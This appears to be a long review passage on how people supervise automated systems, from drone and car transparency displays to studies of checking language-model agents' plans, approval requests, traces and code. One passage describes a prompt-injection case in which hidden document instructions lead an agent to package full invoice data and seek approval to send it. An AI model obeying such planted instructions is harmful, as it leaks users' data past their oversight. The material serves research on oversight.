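Solomon and colleagues' comparison of old and new versions seems the easiest of these ideas to transfer, because it needs only the agents' behaviour and a way to score the results. When a company replaces the model behind its flight assistant, it could run both versions on the same thousand requests, without buying anything, and show customers the trips where the results differ most. Customers might learn from the largest price difference that the new version had started to add insurance, but they wouldn't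 learn that it also shared passport details with more websites unless the company had scored that too.

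## Experiments with automated vehicles, robots and supervised drones

Most people in the game experiments watched recordings, so they could not intervene. In experiments with vehicles, robots and drones, participants supervise a moving machine and may have to decide within seconds whether to step in. Many of these studies come from military laboratories, which want one operator to supervise several unmanned vehicles.

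### The three-level transparency model

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out what a supervisor's display should contain. It builds on *situation awareness*, the engineer Mica Endsley's term for a person's knowledge of a changing environment, which involves noticing what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Chen and colleagues turned these into three levels of information about the machine. The table applies these levels to an invented drone that carries medical supplies.

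| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the machine is doing: its state, goal and proposed action | Heading for the field hospital along the river, battery at 60% |
| 2 | Why: its reasoning and the limits it took into account | The direct route crosses thick fog |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | Arrival at 14:20 with 15% of the battery left, or less if the wind picks up |

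Level 2 is an explanation in the sense used so far. Level 3 adds a forecast, which the supervisor can later compare with what happened. If the drone lands with 3% of its battery left, the supervisor learns something about how reliable the drone's forecasts are, even though the delivery succeeded.

Unlike the levels of situation awareness in Endsley's theory, the transparency levels don't have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the expected result. They also expected more information to mean more work, because the operator has to read it.

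They did not expect trust to rise with transparency, because a display that shows that a machine is unreliable should lower trust. The test of a display is therefore calibrated reliance, meaning that people rely on the machine as much as its reliability warrants.

### Tests with drone operators

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested displays of this kind on people who played the operator of several unmanned vehicles. Each person completed 24 missions, eight with each of three displays. In each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. The recommended plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions.

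*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviews this experiment and four others. The table gives percentages from that review, and its first row is calculated from the reported increases.

| Display | Accepted the agent's choice when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | about 76% | about 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
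| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Someone who always took the agent's first choice would have been right in 62.5% of missions. Participants were right in an estimated 68% with the plain display, 80% with reasons and 86% with reasons and uncertainty. Reasons helped participants both accept good plans and reject bad ones. Notes about uncertainty, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", helped almost entirely with rejecting bad plans. Participants didn't take longer to decide or report a higher workload with the fuller displays.

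Participants also trusted the agent's suggestions and decisions more with the fullest display than with the plainest, but their trust in its analysis of information did not change. The higher trust did no visible harm, since participants also overruled more of the agent's mistakes. By Chen and colleagues' reasoning, more openness about an agent that is wrong three times in eight might well have lowered trust instead.

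The experiment's setup also favoured explanations, because the participants knew things the agent had not taken into account and could see what was missing from its list of reasons. Someone without that extra knowledge would have less to compare the list with.

The other experiments in Bhaskara's review gave mixed results. In one, an agent recommended changes to a convoy's route. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, but this benefit disappeared when it also said how old that information was. The researchers thought the added detail made people more complacent because it was ambiguous. For example, fog reported an hour ago may or may not have lifted. In another experiment, people who guided a team of soldiers and a robot used more fuel when the display showed predicted consequences as well as reasons.

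Later work hasn't settled whether showing uncertainty helps. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), participants chose vehicles for missions with automated advice. Greater transparency made them more accurate, but showing the system's confidence in its advice did not. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), greater transparency again improved accuracy, but feedback meant to help people calibrate their trust did not. Mercado and colleagues may have found a benefit from showing uncertainty where Tatasciore and colleagues didn't because a statement like "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" gives the operator something specific to investigate, while a confidence score only indicates how far to trust the whole recommendation. The experiments also differed in other ways.

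In all these route and vehicle choices, the person still made the final decision, so the experiments test advice about machines that act. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* that earlier researchers had always tested transparency together with recommendations. To separate the two, they had 142 students choose between two unmanned vehicles in 120 missions. Some students saw charts of how the system had scored each vehicle, and all of them had recommendations in one half of the experiment but not the other.

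Recommendations made the students faster and more accurate, and the extra charts significantly improved the choice of vehicle only when a recommendation came with them. But recommendations also made the students worse at telling whether the system's charts were correct, probably because they looked less closely once they had an answer. An agent that acts would depend on people doing this kind of checking. If recommendations do reduce scrutiny, a completed action may reduce it further, but this experiment did not include one.

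### What the reviews conclude

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments in safety-critical fields and sorted them by the person's job. This comes close to sorting them by level of autonomy.

| The person's job | Experiments | Effect of greater transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the machine's proposals | 6 | More correct acceptances and rejections in most studies that measured them, with no added workload |
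| Supervise the machine and step in | 5 | Mostly better awareness and performance, with some exceptions |
| Only watch | 6 | Unclear |

The last row is unclear partly because people who can only watch have little performance to measure. The evidence also has common weaknesses, as 12 of the 17 experiments used people without expertise in the task and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people.

The experiment that most resembles a person supervising a software agent is one of the exceptions. It is the third of three that Skraaning and Jamieson ran with licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, displays showed the automation's current activity beside the pump or valve concerned, and in some cases the system also reported it aloud. Operators responded faster and found the work easier. In the third, an agent started up the whole plant by itself, and separate screens listed its past and current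 actions, its next steps and any alerts. These screens brought no clear benefit, and operators detected fewer deviations in the plant.

van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators struggled to watch the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the extra screens drew their attention away. A software agent's trace is also usually a separate list beside the work. The traveller in the earlier examples might do better with a note next to the baggage option on the booking page than with the same note on line 74 of a log. But the third experiment also gave the automation a much larger job, so the separate screens may not have been the cause.

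Reviewers disagree about whether transparency improves performance overall. The model's developers wrote in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that operators' performance had improved consistently across their studies. Rajabiyazdi statistically combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. Transparency may still help in some kinds of task, because an average across ten varied studies can hide such a benefit. But the convoy and fuel results from the developers' own laboratory make their claim of consistent improvement hard to defend.

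Two newer works study automation that acts. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a doctoral thesis on ships that avoid collisions by themselves, found that transparency affected supervisors' situation awareness and performance but not their workload. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army report by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues from November 2025, found almost the opposite. In its experiment, 24 Army aviators handled four tasks at once, with software that could take over some of the work based on its estimate of their workload. The display either showed what the automation was doing and why, or left this out. The aviators either chose when to hand work over or had the automation take it.

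The transparent display increased the aviators' workload and made them worse at understanding and anticipating the situation. It did not significantly change their trust, which depended mainly on whether they chose the handover themselves. When they did, they trusted the automation more, their reliance was better calibrated, and they spent less time checking on the automation while it worked. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the automation's reasoning by default and showing it on demand or in selected phases of a flight.

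This result fits the nuclear experiment better than Mercado and colleagues'. Mercado's participants were judging a plan, and the explanations were about that plan. The aviators had other work to do, and looking at an explanation took attention away from it. The result needs repeating, because the experiment had 24 participants and used computer tasks instead of an aircraft. It still casts doubt on the idea that an agent that acts should describe everything it does to someone who is busy.

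### What a car does, why it does it and when it explains

Passengers and drivers don't have a minute to study a plan before the car brakes. In *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), 64 students used a driving simulator with automatic emergency braking. They drove as normal, but the car braked by itself for obstacles and pedestrians. About a second beforehand, one group heard a voice say "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", and a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead". A fourth group heard nothing.

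Students who heard the reason rated the car higher on an index of how intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable it seemed. Those who heard both the action and the reason felt most anxious, annoyed or frustrated, but they also drove most safely. They ran over the edge of the road 1.06 times on average, compared with 2.81 times for those who heard only "Car is braking".

Koo and colleagues suspect that "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to leave everything to the car, including the steering, which it did not control. If so, partly automated software could have the same problem. An assistant that announces "Checking your booking" may leave a traveller thinking that it also checks the passport number. The driving result is tentative, though, because running off the road was the only one of six safety measures that differed significantly between messages, and each group had only 16 students.

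*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested the timing of explanations in a car that did all the driving. Each of 32 people rode in a simulator under four conditions: the car gave no explanation, explained itself before acting, explained itself afterwards, or explained itself and then asked for approval. The situations included a police vehicle approaching and a car stopped at the roadside, according to the University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?*.

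Du and colleagues found that people trusted and preferred an automated car more when it explained itself before acting. Explanations did not change people's anxiety or workload. The researchers had expected trust to be highest when people could refuse the car's action, but the benefit they report came from the timing of the explanation.

Their review of earlier experiments fits this result. It includes a second study by Koo and colleagues (2016) and studies by Forster and colleagues (2017) and Körber and colleagues (2018). A dash in the table means the review lists no result.

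| Experiment | Explanation came | Trust, acceptance or preference | Anxiety or other bad feelings | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues | Before | Acceptance higher with reasons | Worst with action and reason together | Safest with action and reason together |
| Koo and colleagues, 2016 | Before | Preference higher | Lower | – |
| Forster and colleagues, 2017 | Before | Trust higher | – | – |
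| Körber and colleagues, 2018 | After | No significant change | – | – |
| Du and colleagues | Before or after | Higher when before | No difference | The car did all of it |

Participants in Körber and colleagues' study said they understood the system better after its explanations, although they did not trust it more. People may therefore still learn something useful for the next trip from an explanation given afterwards.

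None of these five results shows that people trusted the car when trust was warranted. A car that gives a plausible reason before a bad manoeuvre might get the same higher rating. The driving column has one real entry because most of the experiments measured how people felt. That is understandable for a fully automated car, but a robotaxi passenger may still have to decide whether to press the stop button or get out at the wrong corner. An experiment testing that decision would need to include some rides on which stopping was the right choice.

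### Motion that shows intent

A robot can also explain itself through movement. Baier and colleagues describe robots that use *legible* behaviour to show what they intend to do, and trace the idea to a 2013 paper by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa.

Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two cups that stand side by side. The shortest path is a straight line, which is *predictable* because someone who already knows the target would expect it. But for most of the reach, the hand heads roughly towards both cups, so someone who doesn't know the target can't tell which it is until the end. A *legible* movement towards the left cup swings out to the left. It is longer and looks slightly exaggerated, but an onlooker can tell much sooner which cup to leave for the robot.

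Researchers have used the same principle to show what a robot *can't* do, for instance by having it make a visible but unsuccessful attempt. These methods need no text or extra screen, so they avoid the competition for attention seen in the nuclear and aviation experiments. But they can't show why the robot is reaching for the left cup, and they help only if someone is watching and the extra movement is less of a problem than a misunderstanding would be.

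### Which explanations earn trust in a robot

In *A tale of two explanations* (2019), Edmonds and colleagues taught a robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps from human demonstrations. The robot combined a model of the forces on its hand with a kind of grammar for the order of the steps. The researchers then showed people different explanations of the robot's behaviour and asked how much they trusted it. People trusted the robot more when they saw detailed displays of its internal decisions as it worked than when they were given a written summary.

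The explanations that earned the most trust did not necessarily describe the parts of the system that contributed most to its success. This matters more than the ranking itself, because a trusted explanation can leave out what people need to know to predict a failure. For example, people may prefer to see a sequence of steps when the robot succeeds mainly by sensing when the cap gives way. A live display also might not earn the most trust if people had to watch it for a whole shift instead of a short demonstration.

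People may also trust a robot that has explained nothing and has just made a mistake. In 2016, Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people to a room, and it guided half of them badly. The researchers then filled the building with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had seen it fail a few minutes earlier. In small follow-up tests with other failures, the robot pointed some participants to a dark room with no visible exit, and most of them still didn't leave by the door they had entered.

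This is a striking case of overtrust, but overtrust is hard to measure in a staged emergency. Participants may have trusted the university, believing that the researchers would not let a robot lead them into danger. They may also have reasoned that a robot that guided them badly to a meeting room could still lead them to a fire exit. The experiment does show that one visible failure is not enough to make people stop following a robot under pressure.

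Rodriguez (2023), in *“Good Enough” Agents*, looked for ways to prevent overtrust. In a study of 119 people who made decisions with different versions of a robot, those who used an embodied version reported more trust and a higher workload. A less reliable robot could help people calibrate their trust, because they saw several errors and learned to recognise them. In two earlier studies of recommendation systems, each with more than 500 people, explanations and control over the system could themselves lead to overtrust. To prevent overtrust in a flight assistant, a company could show new customers examples of its past mistakes rather than make it less reliable.

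### Slower takeover after a failure

Many experiments have tested Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people less able to step in. Human-factors researchers call this effect the *out-of-the-loop* problem. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system and then let the system fail. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. Awareness declined less when people had kept some control, and the researchers thought the decline most likely came from switching from doing the task to watching it.

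Such failures are rare by design, which makes them harder to catch. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a "conundrum" in which supervisors become less likely to notice what matters and step in effectively as automation becomes more reliable.

*Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022) separates advice from action more clearly than most experiments. In a submarine simulation, participants tracked other vessels, classified them and judged how close the vessels would come. Some worked without automation, some with automation that recommended a classification, and some with automation that classified the vessels itself. Late in the task, the automation made a mistake.

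Automation that acted reduced workload and did not harm people's general awareness or their later manual performance. But people using it were less likely to notice when it failed than people who received recommendations. Having to accept each recommendation kept the latter group looking at each vessel. Immediately after the failure, people whose automation had acted also classified vessels less accurately than people who had worked without automation.

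The experiment didn't test acting automation that explained itself, so it doesn't show whether explanations would close the gap. The results with nuclear operators and aviators suggest that a screen full of reasons might not, because people don't have to respond to a displayed reason as they do to a recommendation.

### What should carry over to software agents

The submarine result should also apply to software agents, because it doesn't depend on a moving vehicle. Approving each fare makes a traveller look at it, at least until the approvals become routine, and an assistant that buys by itself removes that occasion to look. The gap may be even wider for software, since a submarine operator sits in front of the screen, while a traveller may be asleep when the assistant buys.

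Mercado and colleagues' result should hold where people know something the agent doesn't. If the assistant says it chose the 6 a.m. flight because it is direct and cheap, a traveller with a dinner the night before can see at once that the assistant didn't account for the dinner. The result is less likely to hold for a task the person delegated because they didn't understand it, such as choosing between two tax treatments.

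Vogl and colleagues' finding about voluntary handovers also seems likely to transfer. It suggests that people should choose when to pass work to an agent, rather than have software take over when it detects that they are busy. However, the aviators were choosing between doing a task and handing it over for a short time, so the finding doesn't show whether people still supervise an agent carefully months after agreeing to use it.

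The benefit of explaining an action beforehand transfers only partly to software agents. Some of it may come from preparing a person for a sudden movement, which software agents don't make. A car's passenger is also certain to be there when the car announces its plan. But a message sent ten seconds before an assistant makes a payment is useless to a traveller who is in a meeting, unless the assistant waits for an answer, which makes the message a request for approval.

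Findings on takeover times transfer least to software agents, because people can usually pause software. The exceptions are steps such as sending an email or deleting a database, where the time to intervene is even shorter than in a car and usually passes unnoticed. Legible motion helps only when people can see the agent work. An agent in a visible browser could open the fare it prefers and pause before it clicks, which would show its intention much as the robot's wide swing does, but one that sends its requests directly to an airline's computer has no visible movement to adjust.

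Drivers can also check explanations in a way that users of software often cannot. A driver told "Obstacle ahead" can look through the windscreen, whereas a traveller told "No cheaper direct flight was available" would have to repeat the search.

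## Experiments with language-model agents

A language-model agent can show its user a plan before it acts, a trace while it works and a summary when it finishes. The experiments on whether these displays help people catch the agent's mistakes date from 2025 and 2026. Most are small, and they use such different agents and tasks that their percentages are hard to compare.

### Reviewing a plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with an agent on six everyday tasks, including booking a flight and making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers studied how taking part in the planning or the execution affected people's trust and the results.

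Taking part helped people repair flawed plans and correct errors during execution, which improved the results. But it did not align their trust with how well the tasks turned out. He and colleagues suspect that plausible plans led people to trust the agent when it was wrong. Taking part also took a lot of mental effort, made people less confident in their decisions and, in some tasks, made the plan worse. A user's edits therefore don't necessarily make a plan safer. For example, a traveller might delete a step that looks redundant, such as checking the baggage rules before comparing fares.

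Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Some plans came from conventional planning software, which was always right. The others came from the language model GPT-4o and were right half the time. One version of the GPT-4o planner came with explanations, and another let people request a rewrite from a step they chose. Each person judged two plans from each planner.

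| Planner | Plans judged correctly | Final trust rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software | 88% | 6.27 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 3.85 |
| GPT-4o with explanations | 88% | Not significantly different from GPT-4o alone |
| GPT-4o with rewriting | 69% | 4.45 |

Trust depended mainly on whether the plans were correct. Explanations significantly improved people's judgment of the plans but barely affected their trust.

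The improvement in judgment is weak evidence that ordinary explanations help, because these explanations told people whether the plan was correct. A typical one stated that the plan was wrong because the robot never moved ball 4 to room 1. People read this before accepting or rejecting the plan, while those who saw only GPT-4o's plan had to decide before learning whether it was correct. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, and an agent that could explain its mistakes this well could correct them instead.

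The lack of effect on trust is easier to interpret, since an explanation that shows a plan to be wrong gives people no reason to trust the planner more. In contrast, rewriting seemed to increase trust and slightly worsen judgment, though neither difference was significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may check a rewritten plan less critically because they assume the planner has corrected itself.

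### Approving a single action

Reviewing an agent's plan can't catch mistakes the agent makes later, so many agents also ask for approval before an action with outside consequences. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a request can look harmless when it isn't. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in one of the documents cause the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, "report.csv", which it then asks for permission to send to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient and the tool, and the request doesn't show what is in the file.

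The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the approval screen. Each person decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Two of the versions contained the same facts. One listed the agent's steps in chronological order, and the other also stated their combined effect, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the supporting steps.

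| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of all steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

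Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary may have helped further. After statistical adjustment, its advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The summary didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved seven of 30 such requests whether they saw the summary or the log.

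The summaries in this experiment were always correct because the researchers supplied them. In practice, they would come from monitoring software that records what the agent does without relying on the agent's own account. Hossain and colleagues tested that software separately, and it detected 89.2% of violations. When the software misses a violation, the reviewer would get a clear, well-sourced summary that leaves it out.

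Unsafe requests were also far more common than they would probably be in ordinary use. If only ten requests in 1,000 were unsafe, the percentages in the table imply that replacing the short description with the summary would stop about three more of them and block about 58 more legitimate ones. The figure of 58 is uncertain because it is based on a difference of seven approvals out of 120. People might also read less carefully when almost every request is harmless, or after hundreds of approvals instead of 12.

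### Reading a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent's finished or ongoing work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a research system that operates a web browser. Its trace lists the planned steps, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

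In the first study, people ran three tasks at once with the existing trace. Among the attempts that finished, the person and the agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders wrong, 5 of 10 collections of tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 calculations of how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer.

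Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or checked further only if something in it seemed odd. Reading the trace could also mislead them. In the pizza order that went wrong, the log recorded three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. This participant needed an account of the agent's work that was accurate as well as usable.

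For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand and placed them beside the original trace. Participants saw completed tasks and judged whether the answers were correct.

| Display | What it showed | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main steps as connected boxes | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
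| Citation | A short text about the answer and process, linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each display was tested with a different set of three tasks, so the specification may have done best partly because its tasks were easier. But the participants' comments support the ranking. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and the flowchart showed little besides the process.

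### Why a reasonable process can hide a mistake

An outline of the aquarium task might read "opened the website, found the ticket prices, multiplied them by four visits, and compared the total with the annual pass". It leaves out whether the agent found the child's price or guessed it, so it looks the same when a wrong guess has made the answer wrong.

As an invented example, suppose an agent is wrong in 20% of its runs, and its process looks reasonable in 95% of the correct runs and 85% of the wrong ones. Seeing that the process looks reasonable lowers the chance of a mistake only from 20% to about 18%. This illustrates how people can read a trace attentively and learn almost nothing about whether the result is right. Looking up the child's price is more informative if it matches in every correct run and in a fifth of the wrong ones, because a match then lowers the chance of a mistake from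 20% to about 5%.

The full trace may contain the missing detail, but the reader has to find it among dozens of correct ones. A shorter display is easier to read but may omit it. People also need to see some of the process. Some people who used the specification felt lost, and they went back to the original trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations.

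### Faster checking and greater confidence

The final interface combined the two approaches. It kept the full trace and added a list of requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant it was unknown whether the agent had met it, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted the claim that it had. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one, and half the answers in each set were wrong.

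| | Original trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The saving of about 40 seconds applies only to the wrong answers that people recognised. Across all answers, the saving was about 12 seconds (*g* = −0.29). The intervals for both estimates include zero.

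The accuracy figures correspond to 35 correct judgments out of 48 with the original trace and 37 with the new interface. The published averages also imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy therefore came entirely from right answers, of which people rejected two with the original trace and none with the new interface. People were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer with the new interface.

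The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's trace, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a tick. This is realistic, because software that builds such a checklist from the trace would copy the same mistake. But it means the checklist repeated the agent's claims in a form that looked like an independent check.

Even the effect on confidence is uncertain, because its interval almost reaches zero. The study was also too small to rule out a useful improvement in error detection. If people had accepted 7 wrong answers with the new interface instead of 11, chance could still have explained the difference.

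People can watch an agent's screen instead of reading about its work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, participants completed eight web tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's browser agent Operator. The websites contained dark patterns, meaning designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make. Participants let a recording of the agent continue if they approved of its actions and skipped ahead if they didn't. According to the summary by Hossain and colleagues, oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and increased their mental load.

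### Silent defects in code

Programmers have an advantage over the people who judged the aquarium prices, because they can run the agent's work and see what it does. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied whether programmers use this advantage well. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some said they deliberately checked less when little was at stake. Others realised they had stopped checking only after a visible failure. One of them found that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist.

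In the experiment, 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python completed six short programming tasks with an agent that edited the code directly. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it passed the check but contained a silent defect. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

Participants left 43 of the 71 silent defects unresolved. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

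Few of them skipped checking altogether. The table shows how far they got.

| What participants did | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 of 71 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects in other ways, one through a general check and one by reading and editing the code.

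The largest drop is between checking something and checking something relevant. One task was to calculate a club member's balance, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its work, wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. A display that lists the requirements no test has covered might therefore help programmers more than one that describes how the agent wrote the code. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest something similar but did not test it. Their experiment shows how checking fails, but not whether an explanation would prevent the failure.

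Programming skill seemed to help people resolve silent defects. Beginners resolved 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. This fits the earlier finding that people who are good at a task are better at judging when to ignore an AI's advice. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

Halfway through, participants saw how well their first three solutions had done. They resolved 28% of the silent defects before this and 51% afterwards, while their confidence stayed about the same. The feedback may have taught them what to look for, but practice with the tasks may also explain the improvement. Seeing the agent fail also seemed to make people briefly more alert. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came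 in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it needs to be tested in a larger study before it can be relied on.

### Low stakes and single sessions

These laboratory studies may make people look either better or worse at checking than they are in daily life. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said the tasks felt unimportant, so they didn't deserve much effort. The same person might have read the code closely if a customer's bill had depended on it.

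Other features of the studies encouraged checking. In the last two trace studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues told participants to decide whether the answer was correct. Many then repeated the task in the browser, which several said they wouldn't do in everyday life. Half or more of the answers were wrong, so suspicion was justified much more often than it would be with a reliable agent. The agent ran on GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but people may be worse at noticing rare mistakes.

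Nobody in these studies supervised an agent for longer than a session, so the results can't show whether people become less attentive and less skilled over months, as both Bainbridge and Mitchell et al. expect, or whether they learn where a particular agent tends to go wrong. Participants in the first trace study thought they would learn an agent's weak points with more time.

### Showing choices that nobody asked for

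Many unwelcome results still fit the user's request. For example, if a family doesn't tell the agent where it lives, the agent has to assume either resident or visitor prices for the aquarium, and it may choose the wrong one. In the first trace study, only two of the 12 participants noticed this assumption. One noticed because the agent mentioned it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

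*Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of beginners who made charts with conversational AI, found that the AI made choices it didn't disclose. Claude, for example, left out data points. The paper recommends that an AI disclose such choices beside the part of the chart they affect, since people who delegate decisions may not know which ones to ask about. But it warns that showing every choice could overwhelm beginners and hide the important ones.

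*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents Sidecar, a program that shows users an agent's choices while the agent is still working. The researchers first interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten often watched the agent to catch wrong assumptions, but they mostly found its trace unreadable. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and some then struggled to get back into the task. Sidecar, a chat window beside the agent's own, reads the trace and displays short notes about decisions the user never specified, such as the formula a party-planning website uses to calculate how many dishes guests should bring. It also suggests ideas to explore, but can't itself change the agent's work.

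Sixteen employees of a large technology company tried Sidecar. Eight made short videos with an agent and eight built small web tools, each doing one task with Sidecar and one without. They spent 13% of the waiting time on other browser tabs with Sidecar and 35% without it. They also felt more involved and thought of more alternatives when using it. Six participants discovered decisions they didn't want while the agent was still running, and one said this made it possible to stop early and save the cost of finishing.

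This attention took more mental effort, and the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. Suggestions that looked too far ahead were tiring, and one designer had no use for notes about an algorithm she had deliberately left to the agent. The study did not measure how many unwanted decisions people missed, because the researchers planted none. It also cannot separate the effect of the notes from that of the chat, because it only compared using Sidecar with not using it at all. Five participants said novelty contributed to their interest, which may fade.

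In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) instead show people what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Their experiment used data analysis, where defensible choices about which variables to include can lead to opposite conclusions. Questions included whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and whether larger groups of capuchin monkeys are more likely to win fights. Each of the 48 participants gave an estimate, saw the results of an AI's analysis and then gave a new estimate. They saw a single analysis for one question and, for the other, a chart of three or nine analyses that showed which choices led to which result.

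The researchers measured deference with the weight of advice, as in the speed-dating experiments. People gave an extreme result 0.28 less weight when they saw several analyses (credible interval 0.15 to 0.41). The reported effect of −0.63 is this difference in standardised units, not a 63% fall in deference. People also spent about 138 seconds longer on the results. They rated the material 0.67 points harder on a nine-point scale and the presentation 0.41 points more demanding.

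The experiment was set up to produce a large effect. When people saw only one analysis, it was always the one with the highest or lowest result, and a more typical analysis would have misled them less. Human experts had also worked out the alternative analyses in advance, whereas an agent would have to identify them itself and might leave out the choice that matters to the user. There was no correct answer, so less deference to an extreme result doesn't prove that people reached better conclusions. Still, the result is useful because people rarely thought of alternatives by themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific variable or statistical model.

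The three displays of unstated choices differ in when they appear and how much they reveal.

| | Requirements and assumptions | Sidecar | Path maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people see the choices | After the run | During the run | After the run |
| What they see | The option the agent took | The option it took, and ideas for next steps | Several options and the result of each |
| Compared with | The original trace | The agent's usual screen | One extreme result |
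| Main benefit | Faster recognition of wrong answers | Six of 16 people noticed unwanted decisions early | Less weight on extreme results |
| Main cost | More confidence in wrong answers | Twice the mental demand | 138 more seconds and more mental effort |

Path maps provide the most useful information because they show whether a choice matters. If the resident and visitor prices lead to the same decision about the annual pass, the family can ignore the difference. However, the agent has to do the work several times. A flight assistant could search with and without checked baggage and compare the totals, but it can't buy both tickets to see which one the traveller prefers.

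Showing more alternatives also seemed to have diminishing returns. Showing nine analyses reduced deference slightly more than showing three, but people found the nine harder to follow. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

### Asking first or showing afterwards

An agent could avoid some choices that users don't want by asking users about them before it starts. Participants in the first trace study liked such questions and wanted more of them, preferably all at once. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most agents at the time instead worked from start to finish and left users to inspect the result.

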